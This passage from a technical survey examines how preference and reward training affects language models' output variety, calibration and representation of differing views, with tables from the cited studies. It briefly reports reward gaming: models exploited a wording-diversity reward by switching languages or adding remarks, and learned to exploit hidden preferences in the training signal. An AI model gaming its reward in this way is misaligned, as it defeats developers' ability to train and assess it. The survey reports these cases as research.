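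The researchers measured distance by meaning, style or a mixture of the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. A reward model trained to predict Reddit votes scored quality. With the mixed measure, the Llama model scored close to the best commercial models on quality. Its stories varied about as much as the human stories in meaning and slightly less in style. GPT-4o's stories varied much less, even when the prompt told it to write something far from its earlier stories.

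Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries instead of full stories, so they could not judge style. The table shows how often the majority chose each side, excluding undecided cases.

| | Diversified DPO against GPT-4o | Diversified DPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Set with the best story | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
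| More varied set | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in quality between diversified and ordinary DPO. The quality question favors variety, because a set whose stories differ more in quality is likely to have a better best story, even if its average is no better. The result therefore applies to a user who reads several drafts and picks one, but it doesn't show that a single draft would be better.

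The method needs several stories per prompt. When each prompt had at most four, its quality score fell, probably because too many preferred stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO and kept part of the gain in variety.

### Choosing unusual winners

DivPO, the method in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keeps the DPO loss and changes which answers enter it. Ordinary pipelines often pair the answer with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Lanchantin and colleagues select pairs as follows:

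1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the reward range in one group and answers near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how far each group extends into the range.
3. From the high-scoring group, choose the most unusual answer as the preferred one.
4. From the low-scoring group, choose the most typical answer as the rejected one.

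An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model selects it. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as ordinary best-against-worst DPO.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, in a fixed format. The training reward was 1 for any correctly formatted answer. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. The table shows this share averaged over the three attributes. The last column is the share multiplied by the number of valid answers, which gives the average number of different values per attribute.

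| | Share of different values | Valid answers | Approximate number of different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 120 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,030 |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,440 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 850 |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 |

"Online" means the model keeps generating new training answers as it learns. The paper's abstract describes the gain from online DPO to online DivPO as 45.6% more diversity, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The number of different values rose more than sixfold.

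The last column also changes how ordinary DPO compares with the starting model. The share of different values tends to fall as the sample grows, so the starting model's share is higher partly because it has fewer than half as many valid answers. By simple count, offline DPO produced more different people than the starting model. Online DPO produced fewer, although every valid person earned the same reward. That drop resembles the collapse in the 1-or-2 task and would be expected if training keeps reinforcing whatever the model already samples most.

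Another task was to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their average quality score was 6.4% lower. The scores came from ArmoRM, the reward model that also selected the training pairs, and no humans evaluated the lists. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 lists included the word "witness". DivPO used 58 different words across its 16 lists for that title, compared with DPO's 31, and the two sets had the same average score.

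The 74.6% gain, which the abstract calls an increase in story diversity, comes from these word lists. To produce whole stories, the researchers gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. The table shows the number of distinct words across 16 stories with the same title.

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
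| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 30%, the gain over DPO shrinks to 15%, with a 2% lower quality score. These results show that varied seeds can make a model's stories more varied, but not what would happen if a model were trained with DivPO to write whole stories.

Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with diversified DPO on Reddit stories. DivPO was usually slightly more varied than DPO but less varied than diversified DPO, and its quality scores tended to be slightly higher. This may be because DivPO discards mediocre preferred stories, whereas diversified DPO can give a lot of weight to an unusual story that was only narrowly preferred to the one it was paired with.

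### Rewarding quality and variety together

DARLING, a reinforcement learning method from Li and colleagues, samples a group of answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to sort them by meaning. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two play on the word "bug" and have quality scores of 0.9. The other two each use a different idea and score 0.8 and 0.2. Each "bug" joke differs from only two of the other three, so its reward falls to 0.6, while the other two jokes keep their full scores. The joke that scored 0.8 now earns the highest reward, and the one that scored 0.2 still earns the lowest because originality can't make up for low quality.

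All the trained models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used a reward model to score quality. They also stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, because this normalization magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. In the table, GPT-4o judged the two quality benchmarks, and the last column counts distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

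| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no normalization | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety of wording, no normalization | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING with normalization | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Li and colleagues compare DARLING mainly with ordinary GRPO and conclude that training for diversity also improves quality. But dropping normalization accounts for nearly all of the quality gain on creative writing and more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. DARLING and GRPO without normalization are effectively tied on creative writing, where the margins of error are about three or four points. The effect on variety is much clearer, at 5.49 distinct answers against 2.28.

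On EQ-Bench, a creative writing test that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged, DARLING was rated 905, GRPO 659 and the starting model 636. DARLING led by the most on originality and avoiding clichés. There is no reported run without normalization on this test, so some of that lead may have the same cause. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO reduced it to 2.31.

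Rewarding varied wording gave the best creative writing score in the table but far fewer distinct answers than DARLING. In mathematics, models exploited this reward by switching languages or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

Like replay and Mesh Learning, DARLING encourages variety and still helped on problems with only one acceptable final answer, in this case in mathematics. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, it raised pass@1 above GRPO's by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains in pass@128 were 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

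Other researchers have also combined the two goals. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use determinantal point processes, which score a whole set of answers and favor sets whose embeddings point in different directions. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes a baseline that multiplies quality by diversity, and optionally by distance from a set of reference answers. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues pretraining on varied creative writing, on the grounds that later reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

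### How these methods relate to the divergence

Diversified DPO and DivPO keep the form of DPO's loss, which comes from a reverse KL penalty, and DARLING keeps GRPO's penalty. All three make the model's output more varied by changing what earns reward.

For diversified DPO, a short calculation makes this explicit. Suppose that readers sometimes prefer one of two stories and sometimes the other. Minimizing the weighted loss then adds log δ to each story's implied reward, so the optimal policy becomes

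π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) δ(y)^(1/β).

Chung and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, doubling a story's deviation multiplies its odds relative to another story by 1,024 (2^10). Real training stops far short of this, and in the Reddit data each pair has only one recorded winner. But the formula shows that training with a reverse KL penalty can still strongly favour unusual answers, as it does in MARA.

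DARLING lowers an answer's reward as similar answers become more common. If two kinds of story have quality scores of 1.0 and 0.9, then with large groups and no KL penalty they earn equal rewards when the better kind makes up about 53% of the output. Under the ordinary objective with a small β, the better kind would make up almost all of it.

Chung and colleagues also applied their weighting to ORPO, a preference method that has no reference model and so no penalty for moving away from one. The weighting increased variety there too, so variety can improve without a divergence penalty of either kind.

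The earlier dialogue experiments and MARA's test bear more directly on the choice of divergence, but neither shows that forward KL clearly adds variety at equal quality. Lanchantin and colleagues compared variety at equal quality, but they changed the strength of the KL penalty, not its direction. On the word-list task, DivPO's output was at least as varied at any given quality score as that of DPO with different values of β or the starting model at different sampling temperatures. A developer who wants more varied writing thus has better evidence for changing the training pairs or the reward than for changing the KL direction.

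### Whether judges agree about good writing

All of these conclusions depend on someone's judgment of quality, and people often disagree about writing. In Chung and colleagues' blind comparison, agreement on which set had the best story was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the comparison between diversified and ordinary DPO, agreement was 0.27 on quality and 0.12 on variety. The automatic measures are therefore stronger evidence than the human votes that diversified DPO was more varied than DPO.

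For 50 of their prompts, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgments. For many pairs, the votes were spread widely across the options. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality or disagreed with each other.

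Part of the drop for similar answers would occur with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies only 30% as much, the same judge's correlation is 0.29, even though its errors are no larger. The result shows that model judges' scores are a poor guide to which of two good answers people prefer, but it doesn't show that these judges are especially weak at comparing similar answers.

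Model judges may do better with less subjective criteria. Hu and colleagues had a language model rate answers to open-ended questions on factual accuracy, supporting evidence, consistency and relevance, which are less a matter of taste than a story's appeal. They found that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Reward models often give different scores to answers that people like equally, and training with a small β greatly amplifies these differences. A bias that would hardly affect a benchmark ranking can therefore remove a whole kind of story from a model's output.

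*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports signs of this even in models trained to preserve diversity. Their stories became less varied in emotional arc and in how they open, two features that measures of wording and embeddings can overlook. A preliminary diagnosis attributes this to hidden preferences in the training signal that the model learned to exploit. A model could therefore write stories with different characters, settings and vocabulary but still begin most of them the same way.

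## Effects on calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Training on preferences or rewards usually makes models overconfident. A mass-covering penalty can limit this overconfidence, but it ties the policy to a reference model that may itself be miscalibrated. Calibration also complicates choosing an objective by the number of acceptable answers, because a question with one correct answer can still require a spread-out distribution when the model can't reliably identify that answer.

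### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

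A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. For example, a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes this as well as miscalibration.

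A model's "confidence" can mean the probability that it gives an answer, or what it states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". An evaluator can read the probability from the token probabilities for multiple-choice questions, or estimate it for longer answers by sampling many times and grouping the answers by meaning. A third kind of calibration applies when someone asks for a random or representative choice. The model can then give answers at the wrong frequencies even though no single answer is wrong, as in the earlier example of the make-believe die. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly calibrated in another.

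### How a reward turns 60% into 98.8%

Suppose a model faces a group of questions that it can't tell apart. Answer A is correct for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it is calibrated. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of giving A rather than B are

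(0.6/0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.05) = 1.5 × e^4,

or about 82 to 1. The policy now gives A 98.8% of the time, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.39.

With a forward KL penalty and the same β, the optimal policy would give A 91.4% of the time, which is less extreme but still far too confident. In this example, the optimal policy is overconfident for any β under either penalty.

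The extra confidence raises accuracy from 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) for the reference model to 59.8% for the trained policy. But a user could get nearly the same accuracy from the reference model by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, and would also learn how uncertain that answer is. Because each question has only one acceptable answer, the matching proposal recommends a mode-seeking objective. This suits a user who wants a single best guess, but not a user who needs to know how far to trust that guess.

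### Staying close to the reference model

The f-DPO paper by Wang and colleagues bounds how much calibration can differ between two policies. For KL, the difference in ECE is at most 2√(2 KL), averaged over prompts, and similar bounds hold for other f-divergences. If the reference model is calibrated, a policy that stays close enough to it should be nearly calibrated too.

The bound is loose. ECE can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 nats, and the policy in the example above is 0.45 nats from its reference. To guarantee that ECE rises by no more than 0.1, the KL would have to stay below 0.00125 nats.

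Taken literally, the bound can also fail, because a tiny change in a model can make its ECE jump. Suppose a model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50% on every question. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If training raises the correct answer to 51% on each question, the answers it gives with 51% confidence are always right and those it gives with 49% confidence are always wrong, so its ECE rises to 0.49. The KL between the two models is only 0.0002 nats, so the bound allows a rise of just 0.04. Smoothed versions of ECE avoid such jumps.

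Wang and colleagues also measured calibration on Anthropic HH, using the six penalties from their dialogue experiment, each with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The model predicted which of two replies people preferred, and its confidence came from the scores it gave each reply. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β. Both trends suggest that moving further from the reference model harms calibration.

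They do not conclude that any one divergence is best for calibration. A ranking at equal β would be hard to interpret because forward KL lets the policy fit the same preferences while moving less. The test also concerns predictions of what people prefer, and its results may not carry over to predictions of whether factual answers are correct.

### Before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides an early and influential comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the pretrained model's probabilities for the four options closely matched its accuracy, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The comparison covers one model and doesn't show which step of post-training caused the change.

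In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

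Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making those answers less likely. Good training should already have made such an easy improvement. In the example above, the average loss is 0.67 nats for the calibrated reference and 1.77 nats for the policy that gives A 98.8% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and their experiments support this.

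This loss amounts to forward KL to the data, so the explanation supports a mass-covering objective. A comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B is consistent with this explanation. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

But the same loss does not guarantee calibration when a model reasons step by step. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer, which it usually can't do on a hard problem.

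### Random choices, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama-3.1 base models with four aligned versions, which had gone through supervised, preference or reward training. One was Meta's instruct model, and the other three came from different stages of an open recipe called Tulu 3. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The aligned models' distance from a uniform distribution, measured by χ², was roughly ten times that of the base models or more. The aligned models strongly favored 7, which was also the base models' most common answer but by a much smaller margin, so alignment seems to have amplified an existing bias.

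When asked for ten numbers at once, the aligned models produced them with more even overall frequencies, but partly because they avoided repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, while truly random sequences and those from the base models most often contained three.

West and Potts tested the models on two games in which a predictable player loses, rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that had access to the models' probabilities and countered their most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

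| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

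The base models did best in every column. In hide-and-seek, much of the decline appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The training examples may not have included much random play.

They also held a small poetry contest between the 70B base model and two aligned models, with five poems per model on each of four topics. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but they didn't find it the most pleasant on any topic and preferred it overall on only one. Preference was moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on people's preferences could therefore make poems less original even if it followed those preferences perfectly.

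Newer work finds the same problem with random choices. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that all 15 instruction-tuned models it tested chose less uniformly than their base versions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 10 chose 7 in 97% of 200 attempts. Between 1 and 100, it most often chose 42, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

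*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models exactly how often to choose each of two actions. When the probabilities were unequal, frontier models almost always chose the same action, even if they could see their earlier choices. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models chose each action roughly equally often if they could see their earlier choices, but did so by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a random player would switch in about half. Reasoning made the models' choices more deterministic.

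These models can often identify the right distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares repeated outputs with a target distribution, cites several studies in which models reasoned correctly about a distribution but failed to sample from it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns no more than a confident mistake. Nothing the model states about its confidence affects its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence q with its answer and use the reward

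R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: on average, a model gets its best score by stating the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances.

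In the example, answering A with an honest 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, answering A with 98.8% confidence earns 0.21, and answering B with an honest 40% confidence earns 0.16. Without the separate reward for correctness, the best strategy would be to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some proper scoring rules favor that strategy even with the reward. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, answering A with 60% confidence would earn −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

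Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from many questions to create uncertainty. The table shows how well calibrated the model's stated confidence was on these questions and on six other datasets. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether each answer is right.

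| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. For models trained on mathematics instead, ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the Brier score and 0.26 without it, at almost the same accuracy. Prompting the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from adding the Brier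 score to the reward. The new reward worked less well on unfamiliar datasets, where ECE was still high at 0.21.

These runs had no KL penalty, so the choice of divergence did not contribute to the improvement. A penalty towards the base model would also have been a poor way to make stated confidence accurate, since the base model's stated confidence was badly wrong.

Training a model to state its confidence honestly does not preserve variety either. Since the expected reward is p², the best policy in the example still answers A every time, but now reports 60% confidence. Other methods reward the distribution of answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples for the same question and wrong answers for disagreeing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach of Damani and colleagues to distributions over several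 answers.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration and accuracy conflict. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals pull training updates in conflicting directions, so they train reasoning and confidence separately. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy and had better calibration. Their argument is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible policy rather than the updates that lead to it. The starting model is another obstacle. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models state such a narrow range of confidences that reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. Teaching the model to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration.

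### Restoring calibration or only preserving it

Whether a mass-covering objective can restore calibration depends on its target. Forward KL to the reference model is lowest when the policy copies the reference, including its errors. If the reference is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, a perfect copy will be too. Forward KL to real outcomes is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so minimizing it can correct a miscalibrated model. This requires only samples of those outcomes, whereas reverse KL requires their probabilities.

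The same approach can improve random choices, where the developer knows the right frequencies. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models on prompts naming a distribution, using either its exact probabilities or samples from it. This training made the models sample more accurately, even from kinds of distribution not in the training data.

If the policy can't match its target, the direction of the divergence affects which way it errs. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove that a student trained to convergence with forward KL on each token has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining KL between them, so an imperfect copy is less certain than its teacher on average. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain, but can make it less certain when the teacher is very hard to imitate. In their experiments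 with Qwen3 models on mathematics, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher they tried. Forward KL could therefore partly correct a teacher's overconfidence, but it would make the student of a calibrated teacher underconfident.

In practice, a supervised loss on correct answers isn't always enough to calibrate a model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning with the supervised loss alone gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Using only a calibration loss brought expected calibration error (ECE) almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25% because the model was close to guessing at random. Fine-tuning with both losses reduced the ECE of a DPO-trained model from 0.195 to 0.024, while adjusting its temperature reduced it to 0.113. A version of the fine-tuning that gave more weight to accuracy reached 0.090.

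A developer can also flatten the policy by giving its entropy more weight, as H-DPO does with weights above 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tested this with Mistral-7B on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ordinary DPO made calibration worse than the base model's, while larger entropy weights made it better, with similar accuracy.

However, one weight can't suit every question. In the example with β = 0.05, a weight of about 10.9 brings the probability of A back from 98.8% to 60%. Suppose that, for another group of questions, the reference model gives A 90% of the time and A is right 90% of the time. With the same weight, the optimal policy gives A only 84% of the time, so it is underconfident on these questions.

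## Effects on the representation of differing human views

When people disagree about a question, a model trained on their pooled preferences tends to give the majority's answer almost every time. Switching the KL penalty from reverse to forward gives minority views more probability, but it doesn't reproduce the split of opinion. Researchers have come closer by giving entropy more weight in the objective or by training on survey answers. Whether a model should reproduce the split depends on what people use it for and whose opinions count, so counting the acceptable answers isn't enough to decide it.

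### Disagreement and equally good answers

Suppose annotators find two jokes equally funny and choose between them at random, but when they compare two answers about the minimum wage, half firmly prefer one and half the other. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of zero. Both prompts also have two acceptable answers, so neither the reward gap nor the number of answers distinguishes the two cases. Yet a model that always tells the first joke disappoints nobody who asks once, whereas always giving the first answer on wages leaves out the view of half the population.

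The proportion of people who hold each view can matter as well. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain should decide differently if its customers split 90 to 10 than if they split 20 to 80, although there are two options in both cases.

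### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They then define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

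| Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a particular view or group when asked to |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does |

The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

A mass-covering objective is most directly useful for distributional pluralism. A developer can use forward KL to fit the policy to a sample of people's answers, just as they can use it to calibrate the policy to real outcomes.

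Overton pluralism requires a range of views within a single reply. A model that always gives the same balanced summary of a debate meets this definition, so even a strongly mode-seeking objective could produce such a model if the reward favored balanced summaries. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning this way to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. Steerable pluralism requires a distribution concentrated on one view once the user has named it. A mass-covering objective could help with this only indirectly, by keeping the model able to express views it rarely offers unprompted.

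Sorensen and colleagues also measured how post-training affects distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 to 0.43 for five pretrained models and 0.41 to 0.56 for six post-trained versions, and each post-trained version was further away than the model it started from. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible.

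### A 70–30 split

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The table applies the optimal-policy formulas to this split and two others, assuming the reference model gives A and B equally often.

| People who prefer B | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 5.6% | 30% | 31.7% |
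| 10% | almost 0 | 2.2% | 10% | 17.8% |
| 1% | almost 0 | 1.1% | 1% | 9.7% |

At β = 0.1, the reverse penalty practically eliminates B, while the forward penalty preserves it at less than a fifth of its true share in the 70–30 case. Reverse KL with β = 1 matches every split exactly because the policy keeps the Bradley-Terry odds, which are 7 to 3 in that case. A forward penalty could match the 70–30 split at a β of about 0.89, but it would need about 0.49 for the 90–10 split, so no single value matches both. At β = 1, the forward penalty greatly exaggerates small minorities. The usual mode-seeking penalty, at the right strength, therefore represents a population better than the mass-covering one.

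That exact match depends on the reference model giving A and B equal probability. If the reference model makes A nine times as likely as B, training with reverse KL at β = 1 gives B a probability of only 4.5%. If the reference model instead makes B nine times as likely as A, B gets 79%, although most people prefer A.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model gives minority preferences almost no weight. They cite earlier work in which models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. They show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the reference model's probabilities still multiply the result.

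They then ask what penalty would make the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. The answer is to drop the reference model and maximize

E_π[r(y) − log π(y)],

which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so it gives A 70% of the time and B 30% whatever the reference model does. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is the only penalty that works for every reward. Xiao and colleagues would require the match only for prompts without a single correct answer. Like the matching proposal, this makes the ideal distribution depend on the kind of question.

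Applied directly, the method produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is from token to token, was about 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over all strings of tokens, but almost all of them are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score meaningless strings. The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only to outputs that the reference model considers likely enough, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

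They tested this conditional version on Anthropic HH. For each test prompt, they generated two replies and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for the two and the reward model's. The table shows the average for the best threshold they tried in each case. Because β also rescales the rewards that the policy is supposed to match, results can be compared only between the two methods within a row.

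| β | Llama-2-7B, standard | Llama-2-7B, conditional | OPT-1.3B, standard | OPT-1.3B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The improvements of 29% and 41% in the abstract come from the value of β with the largest gap for each model. At β = 0.1, the improvement for Llama was 13%. Llama's replies also became much longer, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at β = 1 with a threshold of 0.3. The entropy figures appear to be per-token averages, so the longer replies may still have been more varied as a whole.

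These results show a better match to a reward model, not to a surveyed population. One reason the two can differ is that the method matches preferences between texts, and people can express the same view in many texts. Suppose people prefer any text expressing view A to any text expressing view B by 70–30, but B has ten times as many equally good wordings. A policy that matches this preference between any two texts expresses view B 81% of the time.

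Pairwise preferences can also misrepresent how many people hold each view. Suppose 40% of people favor A, 35% favor B, and 25% favor a compromise, C, which everyone else ranks second. C then beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. If C's supporters split evenly between A and B as their second choice, a preference-matching policy based on a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons would choose C about 45% of the time. That may be a good outcome, but it doesn't reflect the 25% of people who favor C.

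### Separating entropy from closeness

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* keeps the reference model but reduces its influence. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, uses the same entropy weight, w, as H-DPO. With two answers, the optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/w) p(y)^(1/(wβ)),

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Under ordinary DPO, w is 1. With β = 0.1, p is then raised to the tenth power, so an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% if the reference model is even.

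Setting w to 1/β removes the exponent on p. When β = 0.1, w is 10, which also weakens the reference model's influence. In the 70–30 example, with the reference model that favors A by nine to one, B gets about 26%. This is much closer to its true share of 30% than the 4.5% it gets under reverse KL with β = 1.

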